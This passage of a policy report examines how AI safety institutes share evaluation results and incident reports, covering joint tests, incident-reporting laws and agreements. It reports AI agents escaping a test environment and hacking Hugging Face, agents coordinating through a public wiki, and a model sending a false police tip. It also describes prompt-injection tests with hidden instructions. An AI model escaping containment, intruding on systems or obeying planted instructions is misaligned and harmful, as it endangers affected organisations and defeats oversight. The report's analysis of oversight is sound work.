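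Private exchanges would leave few public traces, so the lack of published results doesn't prove that the links are unused. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a broader assessment for the World Internet Conference, provides a rough check. It rated 24 countries on their readiness for risks from advanced AI. One indicator covered notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only 7 countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for these. By comparison, 14 had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation protocols.

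The sample included eight members of the Network, all except Kenya and the EU. Only seven countries had stable arrangements, so at least one of the eight members did not have one.

The score is also a poor measure of actual exchanges, because the researchers accepted cooperation memoranda as evidence of information sharing. Two countries could sign a memorandum, never send each other a finding, and still improve their ratings. But the assessment relied on public documents, so it could also miss frequent confidential exchanges. It stopped at the end of August 2026, before the UK and Canada renewed their partnership.

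Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend cross-border contact points, criteria for escalating a case and deadlines for responding, all of which would fit easily into the existing agreements. For example, two institutes could agree that if one finds that a released model can disable hospital equipment, its duty officer will call the other's within 24 hours. The promise could be non-binding, like the rest of the agreement, but both sides would know if either had broken it.

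### Has the UK become an unplanned hub?

The Network's ten members could form 45 pairs, so the nine published agreements cover one pair in five. Nine is a minimum, since France, Kenya and the EU in particular may have other links. The UK is party to four of the nine, the US and Canada to three each, Australia, South Korea and Singapore to two each, and Japan and the EU to one each. France and Kenya are party to none.

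The UK therefore has the most links, but not by much. If UK AISI closed, the published agreements would still link Australia to Canada, Canada to South Korea, South Korea to the US, and the US to Japan. Singapore and the EU would be linked only to each other, so under these agreements only those two need the UK to reach the other institutes.

Passing a finding along such a chain would be slow. If Japan relied only on published agreements, a finding would have to go through the US, the UK and Singapore to reach the EU. Under originator control, Japan might also have to approve each new recipient. In practice, Japan would probably contact the EU directly or use the Network, since an agreement makes sharing easier but institutes can communicate without one.

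The number of agreements also understates the UK's importance as a source. After UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners for closer work on AI security. Germany is not a member of the Network in its own right, and none of the nine published agreements is between France and the UK, so demand for British findings extends beyond the formal links.

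UK AISI would act as a hub if it regularly passed American findings on to Singapore, or Australian findings to the EU, but there is little public evidence that it does. It is better described as a popular source with a concentration of knowledge. When it published its Mythos result, anyone could read it, and no other institute's information had to pass through London. This position has a different weakness from a hub's, because if UK AISI loses access to new models, as it partly did in September 2026, its partners lose a source that their other agreements may not replace.

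### The case for direct links, and its limits

Direct links have advantages for sensitive work. When only two institutes hold a secret, there are fewer places it could leak from, which gives developers less to worry about and makes a suspected leak easier to trace. The sender can also give the full method to a partner with secure systems and only a summary to another.

Two institutes can also share information faster under their own agreement, because a tester in one can call a tester in the other without asking eight more governments to agree on the wording. This doesn't save time if the sender is still waiting for the developer's consent.

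The main benefit of an agreement between two institutes may be the depth of cooperation it allows. Much of the skill in evaluation is judgement that is hard to write down, such as how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something. Someone who spends six months at another institute can learn this by working beside its testers. Joint tests help in a similar way, because two teams that get different scores from the same model have a reason to find out why. Either activity would be difficult to organise for ten institutes at once.

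The drawbacks grow with the number of institutes that want to take part, because each agreement takes time to negotiate. When South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, it planned memoranda with the UK, the US, Canada, Singapore and Japan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The deal with the US came almost a year later and the one with Canada after about twenty months. An institute with a handful of staff could spend much of its time on negotiations. If it has few findings to offer, potential partners may also see little reason to hurry, although it could be the institute that most needs their findings.

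Separate links can duplicate work for developers too. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies will not want to provide access in many different ways, answer the same questions repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Institutes could avoid some of this duplication by specialising. For example, one might concentrate on whether models help people make biological weapons, while another studies how models work internally.

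However, specialisation makes sharing more important. If the UK tested a model only for biological risks and the US only for hacking, each would depend on the other for the results it lacked. Two institutes that trust each other might accept that. A third institute that had an agreement with only one of them would get only that institute's results, and might not know what the other had found.

Political change is harder to guard against. The American institute's change of name and purpose in 2025 altered what its partners could expect from it, even though many of the same technical questions remained. A bilateral link depends on both governments, so either one can weaken it by changing its priorities, cutting its institute's staff or attaching the link to a trade negotiation. The other institute cannot make its partner respond, even if the agreement is still in place.

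## What passes through the ten-member international network?

None of the published bilateral agreements include France or Kenya, but the Network connects them with the other eight members. In its published work, members exchange test methods, translations and results, mostly on models that anyone could already download. No public document describes a standing channel for confidential results or incident reports.

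### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which announced their "shared ambition" to develop an international network. CSIS noted that Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the network's initial members. Kenya joined without having signed it.

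The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the US as chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists three subjects for the meeting: risk assessment, the testing of large general-purpose models, and the risks of AI-generated images, audio and text. The members had not yet decided how to govern the Network or how often to meet.

Slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, show that the Network's chair was undecided from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 until July. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed the Network's present name, which no longer includes the word "safety". The UK became "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as part of a "re-focus" on the science of measurement.

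In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what the members agreed and disagreed about. In July, the members met in Seoul again and completed their first joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* on automated evaluation.

The US remains a member. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI participates to further technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. CAISI can pursue these aims by helping to write the Network's methods, without sharing any of its findings.

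### What the members promised to share

The Seoul statement was the most ambitious of the Network's texts. It listed steps that governments "may" take, including sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks "as appropriate", and monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, a press release from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, said that the work "will include" both, which was a firmer commitment than the leaders had made.

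Six months later, the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes still included sharing results but left out incidents. On the same occasion, the members published their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which allows for joint risk assessments but lets each member conduct its own. Under the joint statement, anyone handling sensitive information should also consider safety, privacy and commercial interests.

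| Text | Results | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul statement, May 2024 | Possible sharing of information about models, "as appropriate" | Possible monitoring of harms and incidents |
| Mission statement, November 2024 | Plans to share relevant research, and possibly results of domestic evaluations, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Statement on risk assessment, November 2024 | Methods and results to be as transparent as possible, with care over sensitive information | Assessors should monitor harms after release, but no plan to report them to other members |
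| Announcement of the new name, December 2025 | Exchange of knowledge and best practice in measurement | Not mentioned |
| Consensus note, February 2026 | What evaluators should share is an open question | Not mentioned |
| Best-practice document, July 2026 | Evaluators should record their methods and keep full logs, but need not send them to other members | Not mentioned |

The members have largely kept their later, narrower promises, producing joint guidance and running three joint tests. The Network's later texts do not mention the incident monitoring raised at Seoul. The promise about results includes the phrase "as appropriate", so it is hard to tell whether anyone broke it.

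### The 2024 pilot: one model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their experts met weekly to compare notes. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions: GSM8K for school mathematics, SQuAD 2.0 for reading comprehension and MMMLU for knowledge in fourteen languages.

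The members chose the first two benchmarks to find out whether three teams testing the same model would get the same result, though they knew the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell the best models apart. At first, the teams' results differed (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
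| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. To find out why, the institutes exchanged their code and output logs and read the model's answers together.

The cause was a difference in how much text the model could write and how each team's software extracted the final answer. If a model runs out of space before answering, or the software picks out the wrong number, the test can count correct reasoning as a mistake. Singapore's first score implied that the model got about 10 questions in 100 wrong, while the corrected score implied fewer than 4.

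The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was larger, with the British F1 score more than 9 points below the American one, and it did not come from a bug. (F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gives.) The American team asked the model to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The American score was therefore closer to what the model could do with help, and the British score was closer to what it could do without much. Both scores were correct, but a reader who saw only one would not know which of these it measured.

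Only the American team ran MMMLU, a multilingual benchmark. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team gave it worked examples only in English, whatever the language of the question, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, whom an international group could easily find.

### Ten languages and the problem of grading

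In the second exercise, the Network tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore and Japan led this part, and the members presented the first results in Paris in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts from three public datasets. Some prompts were requests for help with violent or non-violent crime, privacy breaches or copyright violations, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

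Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages and sent the answers to the other institutes with a guide to grading them. Each institute then had people grade the answers in one to three languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

The graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The published report does not show which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest at resisting tricks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time.

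English did not always score highest. On privacy, it scored about 8% below the best language for one model and 14% below for the other. An institute that tested only in English could therefore have overestimated some dangers and underestimated others.

A third AI model also graded every answer, so that the members could compare its grades with those of human graders. The AI and human graders disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The rate was also above 5% in Farsi, French and Korean. They disagreed most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of another person's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model advised consulting a lawyer but explained what condition the hair had to be in. The AI grader accepted the answer because of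 the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute had its Cantonese prompts written for Hong Kong, but its graders judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into violating the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A helpful answer would not have broken Canadian law, so the test no longer measured what its designers intended.

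The members based these numbers on a single run in each language, and for most languages only a few people graded the answers. But when a model's answer was acceptable in English and not in another language, or the reverse, the mismatch came from real differences between the answers, rather than the graders' opinions, in more than 80% of cases.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by the UK. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), UK AISI tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. It ran each test ten times, for a total of 800 attempts at the Cybench tasks in two languages and 130,000 answers to the French prompts. The summary gives no scores. This is the clearest published case of non-public material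 moving through the Network, because France had developed the French benchmark for its own use and let UK AISI run it.

All members used UK AISI's Inspect software to read the results of the cybersecurity part, and they agreed on the prompts in advance. They reported that this saved time compared with the pilot, when they had to find the differences afterwards.

Some of the people who worked on these tests came from outside the AI safety institutes. Australia did not yet have an institute, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists five outside groups whose researchers contributed, including a university institute and a security company. Their involvement was harmless because the models and most of the questions were public. To share confidential findings, the Network would need a rule on whether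 such partners count as part of the member.

### The 2025 test of AI agents

The third exercise, which Korea AISI had listed for April to July 2025, was the largest so far. Nine members took part, all except the US. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

Singapore led the first part. Two models, one closed and one open-weight, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated versions of tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. In a third group, a harmless request could go wrong if the agent was careless. For example, an agent might be asked to post a list of tweets,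 one of which contained a password.

The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open-weight model 23%. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to work the tools, so the failure rates do not measure how often the models behaved dangerously. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, often for technical reasons.

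The open-weight model's pass rate on sensitive information was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English, but Canada's reviewers attributed the difference to weaker ability rather than better protection. They looked at what the agent had done and found that it failed to use the tools properly more often in Farsi, so it sometimes started a harmful task and could not finish it. They expect the model to become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

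Grading agents was also harder than grading chatbots. Two AI judges disagreed with human graders on about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. In some cases an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human graders counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some of the AI judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. The published human-graded figures also differ within the report, which gives the closed model's overall pass rate in English as 57% in the Canadian section and 60% in the French one.

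The UK led the hacking part. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped them analyse the results. The three testers ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. They started from the same settings and then changed one at a time.

The choice of benchmark affected the success rate most. With the standard instructions, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly helped. When the testers removed one of their tools, the agents coped fairly well, for example by running Python programs through another tool.

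Faults in the tests also affected the scores. The reviewers searched the records for signs of a problem with the test computer, such as a missing file or a failed internet connection, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The score understated what these agents could do with correct instructions, although a better agent might have found the right file.

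### Why a score can't travel alone

Suppose UK AISI tells Singapore's institute that a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Singapore would need to know which set was used, since Model E's scores on two such sets differed by 57 percentage points. It would also need to know how UK AISI counted the attempts. On about half of the Intercode tasks, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Counting a task as solved when any one of ten attempts succeeds would therefore give a higher score than averaging over all ten.

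Results can also differ because of settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. In the fraud tests, South Korea's institute tried eleven temperatures on the closed model and saw no significant effect. Institutes can't tell in advance which settings will matter for a new model, so they have to report them all when they share results.

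A written summary can also introduce errors. Seah and colleagues found in their detailed analysis that Model E was the one sensitive to temperature, but they named Model F in the same report's list of key findings. The UK AI Security Institute repeats this error in its own summary. An institute that relied on either summary would adjust the wrong model, but it could catch the mistake if it had the underlying records.

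A shared score must also come with information about grading and translation. If an AI judge marked the answers, Singapore would want to know how often people agreed with it in the language tested. If UK AISI tested only in English, Singapore could not assume that the result held in Malay or Mandarin.

In the pilot, the three institutes solved the problem by exchanging code and logs and reading the transcripts together. They could do this freely because the model and the questions were public. In a test of an unreleased model, the transcripts may contain trade secrets, working attack methods and private test questions. So the records that another institute needs to check a dangerous result are often the ones the sender most wants to protect. The sender can protect them by sharing only the score, but then the recipient cannot check it.

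The institutes could partly solve this by agreeing on methods before they test. If Singapore's institute knows that UK AISI follows the same procedure as its own staff, it can learn much more from a score and a short description of the settings. Helping institutes agree on methods is the most practical use of the two documents the Network published in 2026.

### Agreed methods and open questions

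The February consensus note lists eight areas of agreement, several of which address problems in the joint tests. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should check transcripts for faults, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They should also state whether they are measuring a model's best or typical performance, which explains the difference in the SQuAD scores.

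The July document gives instructions for applying these principles. Its most useful idea for sharing results is that testers should always grade answers the same way but may vary how they obtain them. If the grading differs, a difference between two models' results may only reflect a difference between graders. Instructions that bring out the best in one model may not suit another, but how much testers should vary their method depends on the purpose of the test.

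By this standard, the three teams in the pilot did nothing wrong by using different instructions for SQuAD. Their scores would mislead only someone who compared them without knowing the instructions.

The document also warns evaluators against refining their instructions on the questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments and 70 to 80% for refining the test, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the end. It recommends checking AI graders against human judgements on a sample, and keeping complete logs along with the model version, the company that hosted the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. Such records would have made Singapore's low GSM8K score easier to explain.

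The guidance covers automated tests of models using existing questions. It leaves out many of the tests that matter most for dangerous findings, including attempts to get past safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The router trick from the earlier example would come from an attempt to get past safeguards, so the guidance would do little to help institute A describe it to B, C and D.

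The guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, although the 2024 mission statement named this as a task for the Network. Two members could follow the guidance exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was too dangerous to release. The guidance is written for outside evaluators that serve businesses and governments. Members can also use it, but it is not an agreement about their obligations to one another.

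The guidance shows considerable American influence. The Network says its document builds on existing guidance, most notably a NIST publication on automated testing. It also refers readers to a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing logs. The US was absent from the last joint test, so the documents may now be the main way its expertise reaches all the other members.

The February note left five questions open. Should a test start from a theory of how a model's ability could lead to harm? What should evaluators with little money test first? What should they share? How flexible should report templates be? How should they test complete AI systems, rather than the models inside them?

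The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that three members had published by July, each on one of these questions. Singapore wrote about testing complete systems, France about setting priorities, and Canada about what to share. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible about the aims and methods of a test, but would withhold datasets on weapons or hacking and details of successful tricks, because they could help attackers or leak into a model's training data.

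Canada's answer is sensible for publication, but it doesn't settle what one institute may tell another in private. The other nine members may need to know about a technique that is too dangerous to publish. The paper is also one member's view, which the Network has not adopted as a rule. The Network's next guidance will concentrate on testing agents.

### Does the coordinator relay anything?

To relay confidential findings, a network would need a contact point for each member and agreed rules on how to label sensitive material, who may read it and how quickly to respond to urgent messages. None of the Network's founding statements, announcements or guidance describes any of these.

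The members may still have a private channel, and they would have reasons not to publish its details. But governments often mention that such a channel exists, as the UK and Canada did in October 2026 when they referred to Five Eyes channels in their bilateral partnership. The Network has published nothing comparable, even in the announcement that explained the UK's new role.

The UK's role as coordinator appears to be organisational. The December 2025 announcement says that the UK will help shape efforts to develop rigorous measurement. In February 2026, UK AISI wrote that as coordinator it would lead the work of turning members' discussions into guidance. Neither text describes members sending findings to each other through the UK. If the UK stopped coordinating for a month, a meeting or a document would probably be late, but members could still write to each other. On the public evidence,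 then, the coordinator is not a hub in the sense used here. The February note calls the UK coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term, but it doesn't say how the members will choose a successor.

Singapore has come closer to being a hub, but only during individual projects. In the multilingual test and the fraud part of the agent test, its institute ran most of the tests, sent the outputs to the others for grading and combined the results. If Singapore's staff had been unavailable for a month, the other institutes would have had little to grade. This arrangement made sense because one team could keep the settings the same in every language. The risk was also low because the tasks were mostly public and a delay would have held up a research report rather than a warning.

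The joint tests may help confidential sharing indirectly. Testers who have spent weeks finding a fault in each other's code know whom to call and how far to trust the other team's work. These contacts could be especially valuable to France and Kenya, which have no published bilateral agreements. If an institute in either country discovered the router trick, its staff could at least contact colleagues from the last exercise, though they would have to agree on confidentiality case by case.

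Public documents do not show what the Network did during the crises of 2026. UK AISI published its result on Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April, but there is no public record of whether the other members received it earlier or discussed it together. There is also no public record of what the Network did during the weeks in September when British access to American models was in doubt.

Some researchers want a stronger body to track serious security incidents. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international organisation that would keep a register of these incidents and set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The governments at Seoul had listed incident monitoring as a possible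 task for their institutes more than two years earlier.

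## How do reports of AI incidents cross borders?

When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may notice the damage and the agent's developer has the logs, but an AI safety institute in another country learns of the break-in only when someone discloses it. The Network has no published channel for sharing reports of such incidents. Institutes therefore depend on reports that developers are legally required to make, voluntary reporting schemes, and whatever companies choose to announce.

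### What the laws require

Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definition as an incident that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does. Its deadline for a first report depends on the harm and is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

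California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm.
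- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, this list does not require the developer to tell the state. By the time someone is hurt, the thieves may have passed on many more copies.

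New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a law requiring outside safety auditors.

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline |
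|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | EU AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
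| New York's RAISE Act | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| US federal guidance of October 2026 | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary |

Of the bodies that receive compulsory reports, only the AI Office belongs to the Network. The others include California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires, and New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Neither has a published link to an AI safety institute abroad.

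The federal arrangements may change soon. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. If developers end up reporting to defence officials, CAISI will depend on those officials to learn about incidents, and they may classify the information.

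### May the recipient tell another country?

The AI Act allows the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that protects it. UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so it is unclear whether either qualifies. The Commission could avoid the problem by sending them a summary of an incident report without the confidential details. It could also send the full report to a British regulator, but the regulator might not have staff who can interpret it.

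SB 53 lets California officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments as recipients. A report could still reach the UK if California sent it to the federal government and CAISI then passed it to UK AISI under their partnership, but neither step is required. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymized yearly summary. Other countries can read it, but it will come too late to serve as a warning. When Hochul announced the New York law, she also promised yearly reports and did not mention sharing with other governments.

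None of the three laws, then, requires the recipient to tell another country about an incident, even one that is likely to spread there.

### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) takes most of the following dates from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

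- **11–13 July.** The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then made it public within days. OpenAI's own statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, confirms that Hugging Face's announcement came the week before OpenAI's.
- **19 July.** OpenAI detected suspicious activity.
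- **20 July.** OpenAI told Hugging Face.
- **21 July.** OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

The European Commission also heard from OpenAI before the public did. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them "bilaterally", according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Anthropic had just disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. In the United States, the FBI declined to comment on the OpenAI case, Combs (2026) reported on 23 July in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

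The first cross-border warning was therefore a public announcement by the victim, which any institute could read. It probably appeared before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. The Commission was the first government body known to have received a private warning, which came from the company. No public statement shows that the AI Office passed the warning to other members of the Network, or that CAISI alerted its partners. They may have done so privately, but they would have had at most two days before OpenAI's announcement.

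OpenAI later reviewed what its agents had done on the internet during training and testing. It notified the owners of other websites the agents might have affected, including those of governments, universities and public institutions, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor*. A government can learn of an incident abroad this way when its own websites might have been affected. But the notice goes to whoever runs the website, perhaps a transport ministry, and someone there has to realise that the country's AI safety institute would want to see it.

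### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI did not report every incident to Brussels. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In September, other independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this.

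The news reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about DseWiki. ABC Color quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who was asked about the German site and confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv reported in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had told the Commission about the Hugging Face hack but not about DseWiki or RubyGems. Both accounts could be right if Regnier meant the Hugging Face report. Euractiv's account is more specific, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that no formal report on RubyGems had arrived.

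Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, and the law leaves some room for that. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be. The AI Office has since opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers also dispute the Act's scope, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models on the EU market, while a research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the July intrusion.

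California's law, SB 53, leaves a similar gap. The public accounts of the July case mention no deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it to the state would probably depend on whether the agents had "deceived" the company as the law uses the word.

The AI Office can demand information even when a company has not reported an incident. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 29 August, some of them about safety and model monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Providers can face fines for incorrect or misleading answers. But the Office must suspect a problem before it can ask a precise question, and for both RubyGems and DseWiki, the public evidence came from outside researchers.

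### Voluntary channels

The AI Incident Database, the oldest of the voluntary schemes, is a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Sean McGregor began building it in late 2018. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors decide what to include. McGregor wanted the database to become part of a federation in which companies and governments would each collect incidents and share the data. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he writes that this has not happened as he hoped, and he gives one reason for companies and another for governments.

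Companies worry about being sued. A person must show harm to win damages, and an honest internal report on an AI incident describes the harm, its cause and what the company knew. A court can order the company to hand over that report. McGregor cites a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, when roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies already collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without labelling it as harm.

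The obstacle for governments is political, because powerful companies will resist the collection of reports of harm that may help people sue them. Governments have long collected and shared reports of software security flaws, which most people see as useful to both companies and the public. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and expand later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

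McGregor bases this diagnosis on eight years of running the database and advising governments, not on a survey of companies. Later events partly support it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging a public nuisance and breaches of the state's unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the hack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so silence might not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit, but other companies' lawyers may still conclude that a detailed public account is risky.

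Some companies still disclose incidents that nobody else has linked to them. Hoefer reports that Anthropic told the US government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website between May and August, instead of filling in a practice form. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened the delay much, because most of it came before Anthropic knew what had happened.

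Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, have agreed to share information privately about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced the signed agreement in March 2025. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and argues for precisely scoped mechanisms. Because the members operate worldwide, a warning can cross borders within a company as soon as it arrives. Governments are not parties to the agreement, so an institute has no right to see what the companies tell one another.

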